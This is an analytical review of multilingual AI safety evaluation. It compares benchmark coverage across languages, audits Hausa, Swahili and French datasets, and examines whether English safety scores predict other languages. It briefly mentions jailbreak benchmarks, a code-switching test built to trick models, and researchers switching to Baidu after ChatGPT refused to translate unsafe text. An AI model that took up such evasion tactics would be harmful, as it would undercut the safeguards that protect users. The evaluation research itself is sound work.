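*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers from June 2021 to June 2025 and found datasets covering 111 languages besides English. The most common were Chinese (22 datasets), French (19) and Italian (18). Italian appeared in more datasets than Spanish, Arabic or Hindi, though each of those has several times as many speakers.

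One dataset covers 107 languages, so it probably includes almost all of the 111. Coverage looks much thinner when broken down by resource level. The review uses a 2020 scale by Joshi and colleagues that sorts languages into six classes by how much digital text and labelled data they have.

| Class | Typical situation | Datasets with at least one such language |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Plenty of text and labelled data | 89.7% |
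| 4 | Plenty of text, less labelled data | 69.2% |
| 3 | Useful amounts of text, little labelled data | 48.7% |
| 2 | A small but growing stock of labelled data | 28.2% |
| 1 | Very little of either | 20.5% |
| 0 | Practically no usable data | 7.7% |

Even these figures overstate coverage of the lower classes, because a dataset counts towards a class if it includes a single language from it. The figures for language families have the same weakness. The Afro-Asiatic family includes both Hausa and Arabic, and 41% of the datasets cover it, but Arabic presumably accounts for most of those datasets. About a fifth of the datasets cover the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu.

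### How well the sets fit the languages they cover

Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed the quality as well as the coverage of 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026. Of these, 27 test safety. The other ten test capability, meaning general skills such as answering questions or reasoning. Mustafa and Wu included them for methods that safety researchers could borrow.

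Sixteen of the 37 benchmarks centre on low-resource languages: nine of the ten capability benchmarks but only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the capability benchmarks come from projects on African, Indian or Latin American languages. A broader sample of capability benchmarks would surely contain far more English.

The figure of seven out of 27 is more informative because Mustafa and Wu searched for multilingual and non-English safety work of any kind. Excluding the two that are English-only, the proportion is seven of 25, or 28%. If the same proportion held for the 31 datasets in Röttger and colleagues' catalogue that aren't English-only, about nine of the catalogue's 144 datasets, or 6%, would centre on low-resource languages. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples.

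Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions, two of which don't apply to capability benchmarks. On dialect, for example, a benchmark gets 0 if it uses only the standard written language and 2 if it systematically tests dialects or code-switching (mixing languages in one conversation or sentence). On local harm categories, it gets 0 if its makers applied a Western harm taxonomy everywhere and 2 if they derived the categories locally.

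| Dimension | Mean, safety | Mean, capability |
|---|---|---|
| Results reported for each language | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| Attention to scarce data | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| Native data | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| Cultural adaptation | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Measurement of over-refusal | 0.93 | n/a |
| Local harm categories | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Involvement of the community | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Readiness for practical use | 0.78 | n/a |
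| Dialect and code-switching | 0.44 | 0.20 |

The safety benchmarks have their lowest mean score on dialect, where 18 of the 27 score zero and only three score 2. Two of those three are for Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, a mixture of English with Malay, Tamil and Chinese varieties. Singapore's government has also invested in AI safety. The third uses code-switching to trick models. Mustafa and Wu found no comparable benchmark for West Africa, so none of the 27 resembles how the woman in Kano might write if she mixes English and Hausa.

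One of the two researchers did the original scoring. The other rescored 12 of the benchmarks without seeing the first scores, and their scores matched exactly 51% of the time. Their kappa was 0.43, which they call moderate agreement, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Their scores were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but on a three-point scale, scores picked at random would be that close 78% of the time.

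Agreement was good on local harm categories (0.71) and poor on dialect and native data (0.21 each), so the 0.81 figure for harm categories is more trustworthy than the 0.44 figure for dialect. Mustafa and Wu later sharpened the definitions of the four least reliable dimensions and applied them to all 37 benchmarks, so the published kappa doesn't measure agreement under the revised definitions.

Some scores are odd. For example, AraSafe, which has 12,000 prompts from 110 native Arabic speakers, has the same score for native data as MultiJail, which translated 315 English prompts into nine other languages. But careless scoring is unlikely to explain the dialect finding, because even if half of the 18 zeros should have been ones, the mean would still be only 0.78.

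### Three kinds of scarcity

Mustafa and Wu distinguish three shortages that the term "low-resource" tends to conflate. Data scarcity is a lack of text for training models. Evaluation scarcity is a lack of tests designed for the language. Institutional scarcity is a lack of the research groups, annotators and funding needed to make such tests.

The amount of text in a language does not determine whether it has its own safety benchmarks. Researchers often class Bengali as low-resource because there is so little digital text for its roughly 230 million native speakers, but it has at least two purpose-built safety benchmarks, BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench. Arabic and Indonesian also have native-authored benchmarks, and Mustafa and Wu note that the languages with the best native coverage tend to be those in which institutions have invested. Spanish has a great deal of text but, at the end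 of 2024, had no safety dataset of its own in Röttger and colleagues' catalogue.

If research institutions matter more than the amount of text, a country's development could still limit its safety tests, but mainly through universities and research budgets. In that case, a grant to a local research group might lead to far more tests than an increase in online text would. Only a handful of cases support this explanation, however. A proper study would compare the number of native-authored evaluation sets in each language with both the amount of text and the research spending of the countries where people speak it.

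African languages probably suffer from all three shortages. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review from August, started with about 1,500 records and ended with 50 studies. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet, for part of the screening and checked its rejections. They conclude that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than other multilingual regions, and they name three:

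- LSR tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala.
- UbuntuGuard tests models against written policies for African settings, and is the first African benchmark of that type.
- Uhura tests truthfulness and the answering of science questions.

None of these is among the 37 benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review. Their dedicated African safety benchmark is AfriHate, a hate-speech detection dataset of about 75,000 items in 15 languages, which Lemofouet and colleagues don't list. The two reviews, both from the same year, therefore share no dedicated African safety benchmark. Different definitions partly explain this, since AfriHate tests whether a system recognises hateful text, while LSR tests how a model responds to requests for harmful content. Still, the lack of overlap suggests that any single count will be too low.

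Mustafa and Wu describe Central Asia as largely absent, but Lemofouet and colleagues include Qorgau, a 2025 benchmark in Kazakh and Russian.

The African lists together contain four dedicated sets for a continent with well over a thousand languages, so coverage is thin even though the lists disagree. LSR and UbuntuGuard both date from 2026, so a survey that stopped in 2024 would have missed both. Upkeep also matters, because a language with only one test has no replacement when the test's makers stop maintaining it, and Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale.

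### How people make the sets

The cheapest way to cover another language is to translate an existing English set with software. Krasnodębska and colleagues found many sets made this way. They also found teams that had people check a sample of the translations, and others that paid people to translate everything or add new prompts. Other sets are built by collecting social media posts and filtering them with keywords or a program that scores toxicity. Language models can also write the prompts, which people may then correct or adapt to local circumstances.

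Of the 37 benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, eight consist entirely of native-authored material, two of translations from English, and two of synthetic text written by language models. The other 25 mix these types of material. These counts include the review's capability benchmarks.

Mustafa and Wu call translation from English the dominant method, although only two benchmarks rely on it completely. Most of its use is in the mixed group, where the proportion of translated text varies widely. The translated share can be large. In the training data for PolyGuard, a guard model that checks prompts and answers for harmful content in 17 languages, 77% of the 1.91 million examples were machine-translated from English sources. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the accompanying test set combines real multilingual conversations with machine translations that people verified.

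Mustafa and Wu also suggest that researchers are more used to collecting native data in low-resource languages for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks. Their scores don't really support this, since seven of the 27 safety benchmarks get full marks for native data, compared with one of the ten capability benchmarks. The capability benchmarks do, however, involve local communities more.

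Text that is meant to be harmful is particularly hard to translate. SafetyBench, which presents a test in Chinese and English, reports switching to Baidu's translation service because ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe passages and changed others. Even a well-translated set can omit or misrepresent the dangers that matter most in another country. Reuse spreads the original authors' choices further. In Röttger and colleagues' catalogue, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their material from older ones.

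Native authorship avoids some of these problems but needs more organisation. More than 20 institutions worked on AfriHate, with money from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in under-served regions. RTP-LX is a set for detecting toxic text in 28 languages. Microsoft-led researchers paid professional transcreators, who adapt a text to local culture as they translate it, between $19 and $54 an hour to work on it. At those rates, adapting 500 prompts at ten an hour would take 50 hours and cost $950 to $2,700. Review and labelling would add to that, but the total for a modest set in one language is small by the standards of AI development. Finding and coordinating the right people is probably the harder part. AraSafe had contributors from eight countries, but about two-thirds of them came from Egypt.

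Synthetic sets are the easiest to enlarge because language models can write far more requests than most teams could write by hand. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) describes one such set, RefusEU. The researchers translated 14 categories of crime, ten styles of attack and some sample instructions into each target language. Language models then wrote more than 100,000 harmful requests per language, and the researchers kept only those that two guard models agreed were harmful. The finished test has 1,400 requests in each of 12 languages.

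All 12 languages are European. The six that the paper calls low-resource are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, and most speakers of each live in a country in the very high HDI band. Safety sets could therefore cover many more low-resource languages without reaching any more people in lower-HDI countries.

### What developers report

Companies also have private tests, which these catalogues cannot include. The public learns about them mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model. In 2025, Yong and colleagues examined the top models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Of the 24 models that came with a report, 20 supported many languages. Only five of the reports described both safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in multiple languages.

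Developers may have tested the other models without publishing the results, but outsiders had no way to tell. Yong and colleagues also observed that multilingual red-teaming mostly covers the languages developers use in fine-tuning, the stage of training at which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. If so, the languages with the least safety training are also tested the least.

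That count includes none of today's leading models. OpenAI has published a summary of the training data for one of them, GPT-6 Astra, under the European Union's AI Act. It describes the data as multilingual, "with strong English coverage" and substantial amounts of the EU's official languages and other languages from around the world. Hausa and Swahili would belong to the last group, for which the summary gives no figures. The description also covers only training data, and a model can be trained on a language in which nobody has tested its refusals.

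In September, OpenAI updated the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The caution is about tests of the model's general behaviour, but it applies equally to a change of language.

Naming the languages would help, but it wouldn't show how thoroughly the developer tested each one. Onuoha and colleagues point out that when a system card says a developer has evaluated a model in some number of languages, readers will reasonably assume that each test was about as rigorous as the English one. But a developer could truthfully claim 20 languages after running 500 prompts in English and ten in each of the others. If a model gave no harmful answers to ten Hausa prompts, its true unsafe-response rate for similar prompts could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided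 95% confidence interval).

Governments have begun to run their own multilingual tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, published in June 2025, reports the results of a joint exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public testing bodies. The participants came from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Kenya was the only lower-HDI country among them.

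## What does coverage amount to in Hausa, Swahili and French?

*AfriSenti* (2023) introduced a collection of more than 110,000 tweets in 14 African languages, which native speakers labelled by sentiment. The average is almost 8,000 tweets per language, but Hausa has 22,155 and Swahili only 2,401, according to *SemEval-2023 Task 12* (2023), the paper for a competition that used the data. None of the tweets is labelled for harm, although safety researchers have reused them. A developer who knew only the total would greatly overestimate the collection's value for safety work in Swahili.

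For this reason, the August 2026 audit by Onuoha and colleagues assesses each language slice, the part of a multilingual set that is in one language. They chose Hausa, Swahili and French as low-, middle- and high-resource languages. Hausa and Swahili have similar numbers of speakers, about 77 million and 71 to 106 million. But a large web collection holds 2,400 MB of Swahili and only 630 MB of Hausa, according to figures compiled for a newer African safety dataset in *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026).

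For every slice, Onuoha and colleagues filled in a form with 31 fields, including who wrote the items, which harms they cover, how well annotators agreed and whether anyone can download the files. They read the paper's methods section and per-language tables first, then the online repository, then the released files. They found that one set they had listed under Hausa contained no Hausa.

They also needed rules for counting:

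- A dataset that covers two of the languages counts as one dataset and two slices.
- A study that only retests existing prompts doesn't count as a dataset.
- A dataset that merges and relabels older ones counts once.

The audit found 21 resources, made up of 20 datasets and one retest. Four of the resources cover two of the three languages, so the 21 resources give 25 slices, with seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. One Swahili slice comes from the joint testing by national institutes and covers none of the audit's six harm categories.

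The audit rates each language on six kinds of gap.

| Kind of gap | What goes wrong | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Items are translated or machine-written | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Annotation | Agreement is low or unreported | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
| Access | Files are missing, restricted or unlicensed | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Harm categories | Some harms have no native-authored text | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
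| Reuse | Several datasets contain the same text | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality | A study's own figures favour one language | Below threshold | Above threshold | Not measured |

### Which harms the data cover

The next table gives the best material that the audit found for each harm. "Native" means that people wrote the text in that language.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
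| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Transcreated | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native (incitement only) | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Transcreated | Native |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic | Native | Translated |

French and Swahili each have native text for four of the six harm categories, and Hausa has it for two. The audit rates the gap as mild for French and moderate for Swahili, although both languages lack native text for two categories and the audit's stated criterion is the number of categories without it.

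These totals depend on very few projects. All the native French text on self-harm and sexual content comes from Aya Red-teaming, a set of about 900 prompts. Without it, French would have two categories, like Hausa. Swahili's misinformation data comes from PolitiKweli, a set of political tweets of which 6,345 mix Swahili with English and only 211 are purely Swahili. Swahili's incitement data comes from the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, where about 8% of the passages are purely Swahili. Both datasets may suit Kenyans who mix the two languages better than people who write only in Swahili.

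No dataset in the audit, native or translated, has a self-harm label in Hausa. Some Hausa prompts may still concern self-harm, because the audit uses each dataset's own categories. AfriGuard, which came out in October, has 1,964 prompts in Hausa and 1,962 in Swahili. None of its ten categories is self-harm, but Azime and colleagues warned their annotators that they might see such content. A prompt about suicide could be filed under "unsafe or high-risk advice". A tester could not then easily calculate an unsafe-response rate for self-harm in Hausa.

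The audit also missed some datasets, which Onuoha and colleagues expected because they found their material through citations and targeted searches. Said and Sani (2025) had already built HausaSafety, a set of adversarial prompts about West African threats such as "Yahoo-Yahoo" fraud. For *Amplify Initiative* (2025), 155 experts, among them doctors, teachers and religious leaders, wrote 8,091 queries in English and six African languages, including Swahili but not Hausa.

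A third omission is GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, which tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* dates to 29 July. It contains roughly 1,400 prompts in Swahili and 900 in Hausa, all from a public competition. At least one entrant used self-harm as a category in a submission that included Hausa, so the benchmark may contain what the audit found missing. It is unclear how much of the benchmark is native-authored, because the rules on Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) required every prompt in both its original language and English, and entrants could have written the English first.

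### One pipeline, two languages

The audit's only measured comparison between languages comes from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether guard models can apply written policies. The team took English queries from the Amplify collection and had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for answering each one. Two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules. The team translated everything into the African languages with Google Translate and used a GPT-based program to score the translations out of 100. One native speaker for each of four languages checked 20 examples, and the team then set the minimum acceptable score at 70.

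The conversations translated well, averaging 93.31 in Hausa and 96.99 in Swahili. The policies averaged 93.30 in Swahili but only 66.37 in Hausa. Both languages went through the same process, so Onuoha and colleagues consider this gap their strongest evidence that data quality falls with resource level. They add that the UbuntuGuard team released the Hausa material even though it was below the team's own threshold.

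That criticism is only partly right, because the 66.37 is an average over 468 Hausa test pairs, each consisting of a policy and a conversation, before filtering. Abdullahi and colleagues then dropped every pair in which either part fell below the threshold. This removed 41% of the Hausa pairs, leaving 278, but none of the 435 Swahili pairs.

The quality of the training data is more doubtful because the team scored only the test pairs. If the same proportion of Hausa's 1,656 training entries were below standard, that would be about 670 entries. The team said it excluded languages with an average below 70, but it excluded only Tumbuka, although Hausa and five others scored below 70 on policies.

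Those other languages also make it doubtful that resource level explains the difference. For six of them, the policy scores can be compared with the amounts of web text that Azime and colleagues list.

| Language | Web text (MB) | Policy translation score |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 2,400 | 93.30 |
| Hausa | 630 | 66.37 |
| Zulu | 257 | 82.85 |
| Igbo | 251 | 42.62 |
| Yoruba | 239 | 54.32 |
| Akan (Twi) | 25 | 94.70 |

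The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.03, practically zero. Without Akan it would be 0.80, but Ewe, also from Ghana, scored 95.33, which makes Akan's result look less like a fluke. The scoring program may judge some languages less reliably than others. Hausa policies probably translated worse than Swahili ones, but comparing two languages can't show that scarce web text was the reason.

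### How the counts inflate

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with 986 prompts in Hausa, but the audit found only 300 in the released files. Those 300 are translations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts, plus a second version of the 100 harmful ones with African names and places.

The missing 686 are Hausa and mixed Hausa-English versions of 343 requests that people in Nigeria wrote in English, so the release lacks the most local part of the benchmark. Onuoha and colleagues say that the team hadn't uploaded it. But the activity log on Hugging Face, which hosts the data, has an entry about removing the two missing parts' "configs", so the team may have taken the parts down, or at least removed their listing.

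Even the full 986 come from only 443 harmful and 100 harmless requests, so counting them overstates their variety. They are also not native-authored in the audit's sense, because Akinode and colleagues translated the English with software and then had native speakers correct it.

Other Hausa data is even harder to obtain. The NaijaOffens repository lists 17,150 tweets, but the folder that should contain them doesn't exist. The audit reports dropping this dataset but still includes it in its totals, which would be 19 datasets and 24 slices without it. HOC, a collection of offensive posts, is available only on request, and none of the three versions of its paper gives its size.

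The audit counts five native Hausa slices, including these two. The other three are AfriSenti, which has no harm labels; LSR, which has 14 prompts outside the six harm categories; and AfriHate. AfriHate is therefore the only dataset in the audit from which a developer can download native Hausa text with labels for any of the six harms.

Swahili has more data, but much of it overlaps. A political hate-speech dataset reports 101,014 tweets, which would roughly quadruple the audit's Swahili total if they were all new. However, it merges three older collections: AfriSenti, PolitiKweli and a Kenyan hate-speech corpus by Ombui and colleagues. AfriHate's Swahili slice draws on the same three. Four of the audit's ten Swahili slices therefore share a pool of tweets under different labels, so a classifier's scores on those four aren't independent.

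The audit doesn't give the number of tweets they share. AfriSenti has at most 3,014 tweets in Swahili and PolitiKweli has 6,556, so those two sources could supply less than a tenth of the 101,014. Most of the rest presumably comes from the Ombui corpus, for which the audit gives no separate count. The overlap is real, but its size depends mainly on how much each team took from the Ombui corpus.

Reuse can also carry over earlier decisions that don't suit the new purpose. Onuoha and colleagues note that a sentiment collection in their audit, evidently AfriSenti, was made with offensive content removed, but a hate-speech dataset needs that content.

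### From Twitter into the safety data

Ten of the 17 Hausa and Swahili slices are native, and nine of those draw on Twitter. The exception appears to be LSR, whose author wrote the prompts. Two of the nine also use other platforms. HOC includes Facebook posts, and *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (2022) lists Telegram groups and direct messages among XTREMESPEECH's sources.

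Social-media text is linked to safety data most directly through the native text that developers use to train and test their classifiers. People who don't tweet in Hausa or Swahili contribute almost nothing to that text. The link is much weaker for requests that test whether a model refuses, because people or language models write most of those specifically for testing.

Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, confirm the reliance on Twitter and describe further steps that narrowed the selection. Their team, which includes several researchers at Bayero University in Kano, collected tweets from 2012 to 2023. Twitter's data service couldn't search by language for Hausa or Swahili, so they searched by keywords, hashtags, user names and locations. They used 36 hateful and 149 abusive keywords for Hausa. Native speakers suggested some of these, and social-media users suggested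 others when influencers they followed asked for them.

Most of the Hausa tweets the team found were harmless, partly because the same word can mean different things in different places. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. The team therefore had annotators pick out tweets that looked hateful or abusive before the main labelling began. The final Hausa data has 343 hateful, 2,336 abusive and 3,965 neutral tweets, but because of this selection, the proportions are a poor guide to how common hate speech is in Hausa.

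Muhammad and colleagues also recorded whom the hateful tweets attack. Their Hausa figures add up to only 72 targets, 32 of them ethnic and 38 religious. That is fewer than the number of hateful tweets, though each should have at least one target. The figures must be incomplete or wrong, so it is hard to tell how well the data covers ethnic hatred.

An insult used at a market in Kano or in a private chat group can enter AfriHate only if someone also tweeted it publicly and the dataset's search found it. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that selection bias is unavoidable. Testing an AfriHate-trained classifier on Hausa text from Facebook or private chats would show how much this bias matters.

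### Where the order breaks down

French has the most resources of the three languages and Hausa the fewest, but coverage does not always follow that order. For example, a research team collected Swahili misinformation data around an election, and the audit found no team that had done the same in French. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that coverage also depends on what local researchers choose to work on.

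Annotator agreement is the other main exception, but the evidence is thinner than the audit's "severe" rating for Swahili suggests. Only six of the 25 slices report agreement for their own language. On kappa or similar scales, the two Hausa figures are 0.75 and 0.66, the three Swahili figures are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.13, and the only French figure is about 0.47, which is lower than two of the Swahili figures. The 0.13 comes from XTREMESPEECH, whose annotators graded passages as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that these grades, designed for comparing countries, don't match distinctions that Kenyans make.

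AfriHate allows a closer comparison because it reports the same statistic for both African languages. With three labels to choose from, chance agreement is taken as one in three, and the score is

κ = (P − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

where P is the proportion of pairs of annotators who agree. Hausa's 0.75 means that pairs agreed about 83% of the time, and Swahili's 0.55 means 70%.

Much of this difference may come from how the tweets were selected. Muhammad and colleagues had annotators pick out likely hateful or abusive tweets in advance for Hausa but not for Swahili, and they believe this raised agreement. Across AfriHate's 15 languages, agreement averages 0.73 in the eight with this step and 0.58 in the seven without it. Hausa and Swahili are each close to their group's average.

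AfriGuard's prompts are more clearly safe or unsafe, and agreement is 0.99 in both languages, although the team had asked annotators to recheck their work where agreement was low. Swahili's low scores are therefore probably due more to how researchers chose and labelled the texts than to the language itself.

The audit's own ratings are also uncertain. One person rated each slice, and although the team discussed doubtful cases, nobody tested whether a second person would give the same ratings. The audit is also not fully independent of Mustafa and Wu's review of 37 benchmarks, because Mustafa mentored the team.

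With only three languages, an apparent trend can easily arise by chance. Onuoha and colleagues find that two kinds of gap, provenance and access, worsen steadily from French to Swahili to Hausa. Three languages can come in six orders, so a given kind of gap has a one-in-six chance of matching the expected order if resource level has no effect. For the five kinds of gap that the audit rates in all three languages, the chance of at least two matches is

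1 − (5/6)⁵ − 5 × (1/6) × (5/6)⁴ = 0.20

This assumes that the gaps are independent and that no two languages tie. The audit gives good reason to distrust headline claims about coverage in Hausa, but only a study of many more languages could establish that such problems are generally worse in languages with fewer resources.

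## Does safety measured in English predict safety in other languages?

The thin coverage of Hausa and Swahili would matter much less if English results also held in those languages. A developer deciding whether to release a model in northern Nigeria needs to know how often it gives harmful answers in Hausa. A clinic choosing between two models only needs to know which one is safer. English scores might be enough to rank the two models even if they don't predict how often either one gives harmful answers in Hausa.

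### The 2023 finding and a local test

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) made the first broad comparison. It introduced XSafety, which has the same 2,800 prompts in ten widely spoken languages, and used it to test four models of the time. All four were less safe outside English. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
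| English | 1.0% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| Average of other languages | 15.9% | 18.7% | 23.6% | 33.4% |
| Bengali | 37.4% | 21.9% | Not supported | 81.6% |

A model that is safer in English can be less safe in other languages. Vicuna gave fewer unsafe answers than PaLM-2 in English but nearly twice as many in other languages.

In XSafety, an average of 16.7% of the four models' answers in Chinese were unsafe, compared with 8.0% in English. The prompts' origin doesn't explain the lower English rate, because 13 of the 14 categories came from a Chinese collection. But all four models are long out of date, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

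For *SeaExam and SeaBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had native linguists write questions in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese instead of translating them. Nine small models averaged 5.02 out of 10 on the safety questions, about 20% below their best category, science and technology. Liu and colleagues suspect that developers had done most of the safety training in the models' main languages. SeaBench can't confirm this because it has no English questions, and the models might have done just as badly on safety in English. The safety score also rests on few questions, since each language has only 100 across ten categories.

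### What 12.8% agreement means

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports a much more alarming figure of only 12.8% agreement between languages in safety judgments. It says identical prompts get different judgments "in nearly 90% of cases when the language changes". Pattnayak and Chowdhuri wrote 500 prompts in English about subjects such as caste, religion and health, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages, giving 6,000 prompts in all. Ten models answered every prompt, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

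A reader could easily take this to mean that switching from Hindi to Tamil changes the verdict nine times out of ten. It doesn't, because a prompt counts as consistent only if a model's answers in all the languages get the same label. Suppose that each language independently gives a prompt's usual label 84.3% of the time. The chance that all twelve do so is

0.843¹² = 0.129

which is almost exactly the reported figure. Under the same assumption, any two of the languages would agree at least 71% of the time (0.843²).

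Languages probably don't deviate independently, and without assuming they do, we can infer very little about the typical language from the 12.8%. If exactly one language differed on every inconsistent prompt, the average share of languages giving the usual label would be 0.128 + 0.872 × 11/12, or 93%. If the four labels split evenly on all those prompts, it would be 0.128 + 0.872 × 1/4, or 35%. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also list a "consistency" score for each model, from 58% to 85%, but they don't give its formula.

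Some of the measured disagreement between languages comes from the labeling. The judge's instructions count an appropriate refusal as "safe" but also include a separate label for refusals, so a model that declined a request in all twelve languages could still be scored as inconsistent. Judging errors also lower measured consistency. In a sample of 400 answers, the judge called 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. If such errors occurred at random, a perfectly consistent model would score only about 22% (0.88¹²).

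IndicSafe provides evidence that model behaviour varies by language. The share of answers labelled safe was generally higher in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia and Punjabi, and the standard deviation of that share across languages ranged from 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. The differences between models were larger. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers 1% of the time, and Qwen1.5, a small older model, did so 50% of the time. For a user in India, the choice of model probably mattered more than the language they typed in.

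The 12.8% figure also covers only the translations, so it doesn't compare English with other languages. A second figure comes closer, with 63.3% of the prompts classed as harmful in English also labelled harmful in most cases in other languages. However, the definition behind this second figure is loose and mixes majorities of languages with majorities of models.

### Rankings transfer better than rates

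*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison. It tested nine models on about 45,000 items in 12 languages, using native, translated and transcreated text. Its vulnerability score combines how well a model recognises harmful prompts with how it answers them, and lower scores are better. The averages in the third column below come from its results for each language.

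| Model | English | Average of 11 other languages | Best language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 15.6 | Thai (5.9) |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 21.7 | English |
| Mistral 7B | 17.4 | 27.6 | English |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.6 | 31.0 | English |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.7 | 34.3 | English |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.6 | 24.1 | Thai (20.6) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.7 | 32.2 | Vietnamese (26.8) |
| Phi-4 | 33.2 | 37.4 | Malay (31.6) |
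| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 36.4 | Korean (31.0) |

Eight of the nine models did better in English than on average in the other languages, but only four did best in English.

Models that were safer in English were usually safer in the other languages too. Across the nine models, the English score and the average score in the other languages correlate at 0.86, though with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. The correlation is lower for Bengali (0.76) and Malay (0.64), the two languages that Ning and colleagues class as low-resource.

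The size of the gap is much harder to predict. Mistral's score was 10 points worse outside English and Qwen's was 3.5 points better. A developer with only the English scores would not have known which to expect.

LinguaSafe is also better suited to ranking models than to comparing languages. Much of its material differs across languages, so a model may score worse in Hungarian than in English because the Hungarian items are harder. Comparisons between models are fairer because the models all answer the same Hungarian items.

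### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

To compare safety across languages, a test needs the same prompts in each language and a way to separate the difficulty of a prompt from the effect of the language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a Stanford study from May 2026, Zhang, Patel and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here, the language models are treated as students and safe responses as right answers.

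Zhang and colleagues used the 3,150 prompts of MultiJail, whose ten languages include Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them the companies' smaller and cheaper versions. They ran nearly every model at several levels of randomness in its answers, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million or so responses.

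Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | What it measures | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general safety | Model |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Prompt |
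| γ | How much harder the language is in general | Language |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond everything else | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

In an invented example, a model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1. In English, the probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 0.88. In another language, the model might be slightly less safe (δ = −0.2), the language somewhat harder (γ = 0.3) and this prompt harder still (τ = 0.5). Since (2 − 0.2) − (0 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 1, the probability of a safe answer falls to σ(1), or 0.73, and the probability of a harmful answer rises from 12% to 27%.

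An ordinary unsafe-response rate would show only that rise. Under the formula, half of the lost point comes from the particular prompt, so someone should check that prompt's translation before retraining the model. If the whole point had come from δ, the model would need more safety training in that language.

The data alone can't determine this split, because a language in which every prompt is a little harder looks the same as a harder language. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and assumed that their τ was close to zero. Such choices hardly affect the ranking of models but have more effect on the list of problem prompts. When the researchers replaced English with another reference language, on average only about 55 of the 100 prompts with the largest τ remained in that group.

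### Models that were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English. These include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Claude's five. Pooled over all Grok configurations, 22.0% of English answers were harmful, compared with 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models often showed the older pattern, giving harmful answers most often in Swahili or Javanese.

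The 22 configurations are not independent, since different settings of the same model behave similarly. Counting each model once gives a similar proportion, 6 of 16. Excluding Grok lowers the proportion of configurations to 6 of 45, or 13%. For DeepSeek, the reversal also involves small differences, because only about 3% of its answers were harmful overall.

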